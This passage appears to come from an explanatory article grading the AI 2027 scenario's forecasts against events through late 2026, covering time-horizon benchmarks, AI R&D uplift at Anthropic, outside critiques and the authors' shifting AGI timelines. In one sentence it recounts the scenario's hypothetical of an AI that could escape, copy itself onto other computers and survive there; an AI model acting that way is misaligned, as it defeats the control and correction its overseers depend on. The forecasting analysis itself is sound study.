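Some forecasters therefore estimate the horizon from other benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise in the ECI. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is roughly one and a half to two doublings short of 120 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the prediction would come true around the middle of 2027. This assumes that the relation between the two measures still holds for tasks much longer than those METR can use to test it.

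AI companies have also begun to publish results from their own work, which are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of its researchers' tasks that coding agents complete on their own. Between March and October 2026, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

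Naam uses such data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Three working weeks is 450 times as long as 16 minutes.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a much smaller difference between METR's tasks and company work. Compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is only two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks at AI companies. It is about 20 times longer, and possibly more than 100 times, on programming tasks with results that are easy and cheap to check.

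Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of success rate. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, about eight times the 80% horizon that Naam calculates from the same company's data. In real work, agents also fail at short tasks because an instruction is vague or a tool breaks, and these failures lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. Times also differ between the two kinds of task. METR times skilled programmers, and Naam reports that an expert who knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster.

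*AI 2027*'s prediction is about tasks like METR's, so it would be unfair to mark it wrong because of OpenAI's 16-minute figure. Naam acknowledges that the scenario's authors knew real work might be much harder than a benchmark task of the same length. But the scenario uses the horizon to estimate when AI can take over an AI company's programming, and the company's own work is the more relevant test of that. For now, the best grade is that the horizon is probably behind schedule, by an amount nobody can measure.

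### Uplift

Estimates of uplift vary even more, partly because they measure different things:

| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, February 2026 | Programmers' speed with AI | 1.04–1.2 |
| Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, private estimate | Labour in AI research | 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo's median, August 2026 | Coding | 2 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Coding, as reported by staff | 4 |
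| Polls and interviews at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Staff's own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic, November 2026 | Overall pace of AI progress, from all causes | About 2 |

METR thinks its trial result is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. The Anthropic survey results are probably too high, since programmers in METR's earlier trial also overestimated how much AI helped them. But the results rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the staff exaggerated about as much at the beginning as at the end, their coding still sped up a great deal.

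METR's investigation avoided part of this problem by looking at how quickly Anthropic's models improved. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI.

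The Anthropic staff who thought AI made them about 12 times as productive were therefore producing better models only about twice as fast. Exaggeration and the wait for experiments may each explain some of the difference. AI can also let staff do many extra jobs that were not worth doing before.

Lifland and colleagues started from METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They concluded that Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the probability of this happening by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

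That 1.7 isn't directly comparable with the scenario's 1.9, which covers only algorithms, or about half of AI progress. With no speedup in the other half, an overall speedup of 1.7 corresponds to an algorithmic uplift of about 2.4 (the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7). On this rough conversion, the prediction of 1.9 would have come true early, but the lead looks smaller, at two or three months, because uplift in the scenario reaches 3 in January 2027.

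The uncertainty is larger than either lead. METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Converted in the same way, with 80% due to AI, that range gives an uplift of about 1.5 to 4. The scenario has OpenBrain at 1.5 in early 2026 and at 4 in March 2027, when it has a superhuman coder. Anthropic could therefore be more than half a year behind the scenario or several months ahead of it.

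Outsiders can't do much to narrow this range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

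There are also other explanations for the acceleration. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. Much of the case also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. So the team was right to decide in August to estimate public and internal uplift separately.

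In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, a month before Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded uplift as far behind schedule.

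## What did outside graders and critics conclude?

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* and expected slower progress than the scenario's authors did. Before the scenario came out, five FutureSearch forecasters adapted the authors' models and put the median date for the superhuman coder in 2032. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention to slow AI companies down.

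In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), one of the five quoted passages from the story alongside the news and found an "unnerving number of parallels" with real events. The review doesn't use a scale or count items. The writer admits that a story is hard to grade because nobody can measure how many of its details were right.

| In *AI 2027* | What FutureSearch compared it with |
|---|---|
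| Early 2026: the Pentagon quietly expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain | July 2025: Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon |
| May 2027: OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" | February 2026: after Anthropic refuses some of the Pentagon's terms, the defense secretary labels it a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge later blocks |
| Late 2025: the training that teaches Agent-1 to code also makes it a good hacker | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview finds thousands of serious unknown security flaws |
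| January 2027: OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for internal use | April 2026: Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations |

The hacking parallel is the best of these, because the cause matches as well as the event. Anthropic's security testers wrote that the model's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The parallel with the "safety sympathizers" is weak, because in the story a company that works closely with the government pushes out individual employees, whereas the real government tried to blacklist a whole company. FutureSearch concedes that OpenAI, which accepted the terms Anthropic refused, is more like OpenBrain. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove safeguards. The law appears in the story too, but there the government wants to use it to concentrate AI resources.

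Any long story will resemble a year of AI news in some ways, and FutureSearch did not list the passages that failed. The only mismatch it mentioned was China, which has a large part in the story but had been quiet, as far as the public knew. The change in FutureSearch's own forecast is more informative than these resemblances. It moved its date for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031 and still considered March 2027 unlikely.

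### Counting predictions

The author of *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), who works on AI projects in Hamburg and has no connection to the scenario's team, tried to be more systematic. The tracker divides *AI 2027* into 53 predictions. Each has its own web page with the original claim, evidence for and against it, and an explanation of what would change its status. The table gives the count for spring 2026, with shares recalculated for the 44 predictions that anyone could test by then:

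| Status | Predictions | Share of the 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 | 32% |
| Ahead | 3 | 7% |
| On track | 10 | 23% |
| Behind | 4 | 9% |
| Emerging | 13 | 30% |
| Not yet testable | 9 | – |

The author adds up the first three rows to get 27 of 53, or 51%. Excluding the nine predictions that nobody could test yet raises the share to 61%, and also excluding the 13 "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions lowers it to 26%. The "emerging" status makes the biggest difference and is the hardest to interpret. Because the author requires explicit evidence before moving a prediction beyond it, it includes claims that may be coming true as well as claims that may never come true.

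The statuses also combine whether something happened with when. In a later comment on *Checking in on AI-2027*, the tracker's author called the OSWorld target for mid-2025 "basically confirmed, just late". A pace multiplier would include that delay, but it doesn't show in a tally of confirmed predictions.

AI agents now collect the tracker's evidence every week and draft the updates, and the author approves each status change by hand. That is a sensible precaution, since Spicer found that an older model invented dates when he asked it to list the predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. The author also hopes the tracker will create a sense of urgency about safety, so readers have a reason to check the generous grades against the evidence, which is public.

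The tracker's main finding is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. Benchmark scores and computing power were mostly behind schedule, while hacking and the conflict between AI companies and the Pentagon were early. This finding is useful but misleadingly worded, because finding thousands of security flaws is itself a very advanced capability. It would be more accurate to say that AI became good at hacking sooner than its scores on some other tests suggested.

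A tally also depends on which predictions go into it. In May 2025, someone published a different tracker, claiming "100% accuracy". In *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the LessWrong user wingspan (2025) objected that the predictions marked correct were obvious, very general, or already true when the scenario came out. One was that better AI agents are expensive.

On 18 July 2025, wingspan graded only the two benchmark numbers in the mid-2025 chapter. The best OSWorld score was 45.2%, against a predicted 65%, and the best SWE-bench Verified score was about 75%, against a predicted 85%. Wingspan guessed that both targets might take twice as long to reach as predicted. Stretching the whole story by the same factor would move self-improving AI from 2027 to 2029, though wingspan called this highly speculative.

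Lifland replied that "mid-2025" meant the end of August, and apologised for not having said so anywhere. By 18 July, the best SWE-bench Verified score had risen half as much as *AI 2027* predicted, counting from wingspan's starting score of 65%. That is 0.5 times the predicted pace if the deadline was the middle of July, but about 0.7 times if it was the end of August, because only 71% of the time had passed. Lifland agreed that the results should push people towards slightly longer timelines, but thought two early numbers were too little to conclude that the scenario's dates were unlikely.

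By October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* had reached a more favourable verdict. It went through the testable claims in order and concluded that the August predictions had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". Critics in the comments pointed out that the forecast was only four or five months old, so a one-month delay meant events were moving 20–25% slower than predicted. The author accepted the arithmetic but was less pessimistic, noting that at that rate the events of January 2027 would happen around June 2027. Both descriptions fit the same delay, but only the percentage is useful for adjusting later dates.

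### One checkpoint, several grades

SWE-bench Verified produced the widest range of grades, mostly because graders started from different scores. Aaron Staley explained in a comment on wingspan's post that Anthropic published two kinds of score for the same model, one based on a single attempt at each problem and the other on several parallel attempts from which a scoring program selects the best. *AI 2027* did not specify which kind it meant.

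| Figures used | Around April 2025 | Summer 2025 | Share of the predicted rise to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| wingspan | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| AI Futures Project | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Staley, Claude Sonnet with one attempt | 62.3% | 72.7% | 46% |
| Staley, Claude Sonnet with several attempts | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

The recalculation in the last column suggests that the AI Futures Project may have graded itself too harshly. The project used a starting score of 72%, which is higher than either score Staley gives for that time. Its final score of 74.5% belongs to a model that *Checking in on AI-2027* credits with 80% when several attempts count. If the group compared a generous starting score with a strict final one, it made progress look much slower than it was. Using either scoring method for both scores gives about half to two thirds of the predicted rise.

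A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* made a reasonable argument for the strict score, objecting that a model's many attempts could cost more than paying a person to do the work, and that a scoring program designed for one test might not work elsewhere. The post's author replied that the test measures what AI can do at any price. By mid-2026, the tracker's author thought companies had probably passed 85% by their own figures, about 10 to 12 months late. Scores across that period are hard to compare. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed", and in February 2026 Epoch substantially upgraded the software it uses to run models on the test.

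OSWorld had a different problem, because the test changed. *AI 2027* made its prediction about the original version, but by autumn 2025 companies were reporting scores on OSWorld-Verified, which fixes bugs in the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% on the new version on 29 September, and four days later a system that ran GPT-5 ten times and chose among the results scored about 70%. Staley objected that the new version might be easier, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the old version and 36% on the new one. But OpenAI's Operator had dropped from 38% to 31%. Staley then withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than predicted. Both versions use a skilled-human baseline of around 70%, so accepting the new scores seems fair, but a grader should say which version they come from.

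In other cases, graders matched the same event to different sentences in the story. The tracker's author compares Mythos Preview's hacking with that of Agent-2, which the story places in early 2027, and considers it about a year early. FutureSearch quotes the sentence about Agent-1 in late 2025, which would make Mythos Preview a few months late. It also quotes the passage in which the safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself onto other computers and survive there, and says Mythos Preview has not reached that level.

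"A good hacker" is so vague that earlier models could have qualified, and Mythos Preview was clearly better than that. But calling Mythos Preview a year early overstates the case, since April 2026 is only nine months before January 2027 and the most dangerous part of the Agent-2 passage had not come true. The scenario's prediction of an 85% score on the hacking test Cybench would be a better basis for a grade, because it specifies both a test and a date.

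The leading company's valuation was easier to check, but people still disagreed about it. *AI 2027* predicted that it would reach $1 trillion by early 2026. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts that spring, Lifland said valuations were about on trend, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed $1 trillion on secondary markets, where investors trade existing stakes. Another reader preferred official figures, which put OpenAI at $852 billion. OpenAI's growth to that figure from $300 billion in April 2025 is 87% of the predicted growth, measured in doublings. The official price can be months old, and a secondary market may involve few trades, so a forecaster should choose in advance which one to use.

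### Whether uplift should outweigh the rest

In 2026, Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, asked whether *AI 2027* was coming true. He questioned how much each prediction should count, but did not regrade them. He considered AI R&D uplift the most important part of the forecast, and the authors had scored it at only 17%. He argued that the overall figure of 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and datacentre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in the real world.

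Newman is right about the importance of uplift, but he misread the number. He wrote that uplift was 17% of the predicted level, but 0.17 is a pace multiplier, meaning that uplift had risen about a sixth as fast as predicted. Lifland corrected him but mistakenly wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, when a multiplier of 0.17 means 83% slower.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also repeated their defence that the score was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. Lifland added that estimates of uplift are educated guesses, since nobody can observe it directly. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* similarly describes the time horizon as more measurable than uplift. Newman accepted the explanation and added two corrections to his article. His argument about weighting still holds, because uplift was behind the story's schedule even with a lower starting level.

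When Newman discussed revenue, he used the 80% score from the February grading. Kokotajlo replied that revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction, and that it is closely related to what AI can do in the real world. Newman agreed that the figures were extraordinary for such a young technology, with OpenAI and Anthropic together at around $60 billion a year. But he thought they were still low given the benchmark results, as one would expect if companies find it hard to fit AI into their work. Lifland thought anecdotes about such difficulties should carry little weight compared with the revenue trend.

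They also disagreed about how much evidence from before strong AGI could show which view of AI progress is right. Newman had written that the predictions of people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who think the future is more complicated do not diverge until strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that this would make all present evidence useless for choosing between the two views, which contradicted the rest of the article. Newman changed the sentence to say that the predictions do not diverge "much".

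Naam questions whether research feedback is getting stronger at all. He points to the short tasks at which AI companies' own agents still fail, and to the higher spending behind the recent acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues credit most of that acceleration to AI. The agents' failures don't rule this out, because an agent that fails at many tasks can still save researchers a lot of time if they can spot the failures easily. The main disagreement is over how much of Anthropic's faster progress came from AI and how much from higher spending.

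### Objections to the story's mechanism

The blogger SE Gyges rejected nearly every important part of *AI 2027* in August 2025. The scenario described the agents of mid-2025 as working "more like employees". Gyges considered this its first real prediction and judged it wrong, because the agents needed far more supervision than any employee. The scenario's authors later marked most of their passages about agents as correct. The phrase was too vague to show who was right, since Gyges compared the agents with a human employee and the authors compared the same products with the chatbots of 2024.

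Gyges also doubted the link between better coding and faster research. According to the scenario's supplement on takeoff, superhuman coders would help by trying many designs, watching experiments and stopping the bad ones early. Gyges replied that a programmer can already stop a failed experiment with one line of code and queue up others. That is true of experiments that fail predictably, but an AI that understood the results could also stop those that were merely uninteresting. The authors already assume limited gains from coding alone, since 200,000 copies of a superhuman coder raise uplift to just 4.

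The scenario's earlier claim was that AI would make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Gyges first took this to mean faster than its competitors. A reader known as S.K., who had reposted the critique with comments, pointed out that the comparison was with the same company without AI. Gyges admitted the mistake but still didn't believe the number. S.K. answered the critique mostly by quoting the scenario and its supplements.

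Gyges's most personal argument was that *AI 2027* reads like a pitch to OpenAI's investors. OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year and needed a breakthrough to justify its spending, and the story has one arrive just in time. Gyges didn't accuse Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, of promoting the company on purpose, but thought he had absorbed its view of the future. S.K. noted that Kokotajlo had left over safety concerns and that the authors say they hope their story won't come true. The origin of a prediction doesn't determine whether it is right, and real revenue, the figure a sales pitch would be most likely to exaggerate, has been higher than the scenario's. Gyges had a stronger case against OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months, which the authors later judged too large.

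Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, attacked a later step, the one from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher. (Another blogger, titotal, had already criticised the model that dates the superhuman coder itself.) To estimate how long this step would take if humans did all the work, the scenario's authors considered four possibilities:

- a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, which takes no extra time
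- a 25% chance that training the missing skills needs no more computing power than the coder did, which takes 2 years
- a 30% chance that it needs more computing power, which takes 5 years
- a 30% chance that it is a scientific problem, which takes 5 years

The weighted average is 3.5 years. The authors estimated that AI would speed up the work about fivefold at first and more as it improved, shrinking the gap to about 0.3 years. Lunt did not object to this arithmetic, but asked why the scientific problem should take 5 years instead of a month or a thousand years. He also suspected that the percentages were all fairly close to 25% because the authors had four options and little idea which was right.

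The result depends on the numbers chosen. If humans would need 20 years to solve the scientific problem, the average rises from 3.5 years to 8, and at the same speedup the gap grows from about four months to about eight. That would delay the events in the story but not prevent them. The speedup is also a guess, and halving it would have nearly the same effect.

Lifland conceded that the forecasts involve "a ton of guesswork", but defended them as some of the best available because the team had spent more time on these questions than almost anyone and had some surveys to draw on. He also suggested a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Lunt thought more disclaimers would not help, because 193 pages of supporting research would still make guesses look like findings. That complaint is fair for a reader who sees only the website.

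Lunt's deeper objection is that language models are the wrong kind of machine. He distinguishes "shallow" thinking, such as recall and arithmetic, from the "deep" thinking that produces good jokes and scientific breakthroughs. A language model passes information through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) to produce each word or part of a word. Lunt compares this to having to write down one word every ten seconds and then forget everything except the words on the page.

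The comparison is exaggerated, because a model can also use stored results from its processing of earlier words. Another reader pointed out that a person can react in about 200 milliseconds and a neuron takes about 1 millisecond to affect its neighbours, so the brain can't take more than about 200 steps in a row during a quick reaction either. Kokotajlo thought written reasoning would probably be enough, and that if it wasn't, several groups were already working on designs with more internal memory.

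The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models alone will not lead to AGI. Lunt links to Marcus's critique of *AI 2027* in a passage about people who don't believe the predictions but think a frightening scenario may get others to act.

### Lunt's rival predictions

Most critics of *AI 2027* explained why it would be wrong without committing themselves to an alternative. Lunt published more than 20 predictions for the end of 2027. Among them:

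- AI does not outperform most programmers or AI researchers, and does not meaningfully improve itself.
- Software projects are not substantially faster, and AI has taken large numbers of jobs only in a few fields.
- People broadly accept that language models have reached a plateau.
- Models still reason in text, and most breakthroughs come from better memory, reasoning or agency, with little increase in general intelligence.
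- AI can beat many video games it hasn't played before, but can't write good books or tell new jokes that are funny.
- The market for AI companions at least doubles.
- No Chinese spies steal a model, and no government committee has the power to pause AI.

Lifland replied that he agreed with most of the list in the median case. He wrote that *AI 2027* had been "roughly my 80th percentile aggressiveness prediction at the time", meaning he thought there was about a one in five chance of progress at least as fast as the story's.

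He then listed the predictions he thought were less than 50% likely. He thought AI might already be able to tell funny new jokes, but he agreed with Lunt about business ideas and scientific breakthroughs. He tentatively disagreed that people would accept that language models had plateaued. He also rejected Lunt's account of where breakthroughs would come from, because he saw better reasoning and the ability to work longer without supervision as increases in general intelligence.

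Because of this overlap, the outcome at the end of 2027 will be weaker evidence of who was right than Lunt hoped. If no superhuman coder exists by then, Lunt will have been correct, but Lifland expected that too. They disagree mostly on the vague predictions about jokes, plateaus and what counts as intelligence. The plateau prediction looks like the best test, and it was going badly for Lunt by late 2026, after METR found that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before.

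A longer deadline would separate Lunt's and Lifland's forecasts more clearly. When Kokotajlo asked for a median date for the superhuman coder, Lunt answered 2050, about two decades later than Lifland's median, but called the number "essentially worthless". He was more confident about what would happen if the scenario did not come true. He feared that people in 2028 would treat warnings about AI the way people in 2013 treated the predicted 2012 apocalypse, which Lifland called a very reasonable concern.

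## How did the authors' timelines change afterwards?

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They define AGI as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By January 2026 their medians were December 2030 and January 2035. Both then moved their dates earlier, and in November 2026 their team gave AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. None of these dates has passed yet, so it is too early to tell whether the forecasts were right.

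### The medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project published a history of both men's forecasts up to January 2026, and its later updates continue the series. In the tables below, "years left" is recalculated as the median date minus the date of the forecast. If a forecaster named only a year, the tables use the middle of that year, as the project does. Years left should fall by one every year if a forecaster doesn't change his mind, so a rise means that he expects a longer wait for AGI than he did before.

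Kokotajlo's medians:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Years left | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | 52 | None (inferred from a 30% chance by 2040) |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 30 | None (inferred from a 40% chance by 2040) |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 9.6 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 7.9 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | None, but he had joined OpenAI |
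| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 | No change |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 | Events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | None, but the team had just published a new model |
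| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 | Fast progress by coding agents |
| August 2026 | Early 2029 or sooner | Under 2.5 | New forecasting methods |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the whole team) | About 1 | Mainly METR's investigation of Anthropic |

Lifland's medians:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Years left | Stated reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2060 | 39 | Similar to Karnofsky's forecast; he suspected that people in AI were biased towards early dates |
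| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14.5 | Probably GPT-4 and a change in Cotra's forecast |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 | Partly spending time with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 7.5 | Early versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model; high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6.2 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8.0 | Corrections to the model; METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
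| November 2025 | 2035 | 9.6 | Early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 8.9 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | 7.3 | Fast progress by coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the whole team) | About 1 | Mainly METR's investigation of Anthropic |

The early rows are approximate because the project counts forecasts of other milestones as forecasts of AGI. Kokotajlo's forecast of November 2020 was about a "point of no return", and another from 2023, which also gave 2027, was about automating 99% of remote jobs. Lifland says he no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind in 2024. One reason he lists is spending time with people who expect AGI soon, which is weak evidence about AGI, though he deserves credit for including it.

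Kokotajlo kept the same date for AGI from December 2022 to January 2025, while the time he expected it to take fell from 4.5 years to 2.5. Over the next twelve months, it rose to 4.9 years. Someone who read only his 2025 forecasts could reasonably have concluded that AGI was getting further away. Ten months later, his forecast was roughly back to the date he had given in 2022.

### The year in the title

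The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was later, so both thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027. The two versions of the team's timelines model, published in a research supplement to the scenario, gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland, one of the supplement's main authors, had a median of 2030 for that milestone because he thought the model might rest on a confusion or leave something out. He added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI.

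In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", and that his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when it was published. His new estimate was "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took this as an admission of failure. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". According to Marcus, American policy had been built on the idea that AGI was imminent, and podcasters who promoted *AI 2027* had refused to let him rebut it.

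On 22 November the team added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027*, explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been the single year they thought most likely, and that their median estimates were "somewhat longer".

Krishnan had some reason to complain. *AI 2027* mentioned its authors' uncertainty several times, but most people who hear of a scenario with a year in its title will assume that its authors expect it to happen that year. The note explaining otherwise came more than seven months after the scenario was published. Marcus went too far when he wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade, and that it was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term". A median of around 2030 implies a roughly even chance of AGI this decade and a substantial chance before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

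### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had moved his predicted date for the end of humanity later. *The Guardian*'s report was the most influential, and outlets in other countries repeated it. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

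The newspapers' comparison mixed different kinds of estimate. The old date was a mode. The new one came from a model run with every setting at its median, which can give a quite different result from the median of many simulations. The model's website displayed Lifland's settings by default, but the articles attributed the result to Kokotajlo, whose own median for full coding automation was late 2029. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025 and Lifland's by three and a half, while the newspapers' comparison implied a move of seven years.

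Antena 3 mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" estimate and that other team members expected later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) instead said that the scenario was only one of the possibilities, which leaves out that 2027 had been the estimate of the most likely year.

The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

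### titotal's critique and the new model

Well before the newspapers noticed, the blogger titotal had attacked the model behind the dates. In a long critique published in June 2025, titotal objected most of all to a version of the time horizon trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. These times add up to a finite total, even for infinitely many doublings:

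> 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After 40 months, the horizon is infinite, whether it started at an hour or a second. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on how capable AI is today. titotal thought the team had given too little reason for choosing this shape, and found that the curve fitted past measurements badly. titotal also showed that a graph the team had been sharing did not match the model.

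There is a case for a shrinking doubling time. A programmer who can complete a two-year project can probably complete a four-year one without learning much more, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks takes many new skills. But this argument doesn't establish how fast the doubling time should shrink, and the predicted date depends heavily on that rate.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing these corrections and METR's trial.

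At the end of December 2025, the team replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model. Its main quantity is "effective compute", meaning the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in methods. The first version worked roughly like this:

1. The forecaster estimates how the time horizon grows as effective compute increases.
2. He chooses the horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This gives the effective compute required.
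3. The model adds the work of AI to the work of human researchers. As AI does more, effective compute grows faster, and the next milestones arrive sooner.

The AI Futures Project had used separate models for when the superhuman coder would arrive and for what followed, and its new model covers both. The new model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier models did, partly because it assumes less help from AI early on.

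The new model affected the two authors differently. Kokotajlo moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 after publication, but most of that shift had already happened by August 2025. Lifland moved from 2033 to 2035 because of the model's early results, but in January 2026 he still put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's date, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's takeoff was too slow because it left out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy.

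### The reversal of April 2026

Three months later, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

They gave four changes to the model as reasons. METR had released a new version of its time horizon tests, with results available for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The new data suggested that horizons were doubling faster, so Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

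To estimate the effects of the last two changes, suppose the 80% horizon is one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. The faster doubling time, which is based on measurements, therefore has about three times the effect of the lower requirement, which is based on Kokotajlo's impression of a model. The actual shift was smaller than the combined 25 months, partly because progress speeds up in the full model.

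The team also had evidence from outside the model. Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Their February grading suggested coding automation in 2028, and some researchers at AI companies kept predicting automated research even sooner. The team gave these researchers' predictions only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed. They argued that the predictions still mattered, because if nobody at the companies believed in coding automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

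In a comment below the update by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, Greenblatt first placed his timeline between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers again and decided that he was close to Lifland. He added that his views weren't very stable when he reflected on them.

### Three ways to date the automated coder

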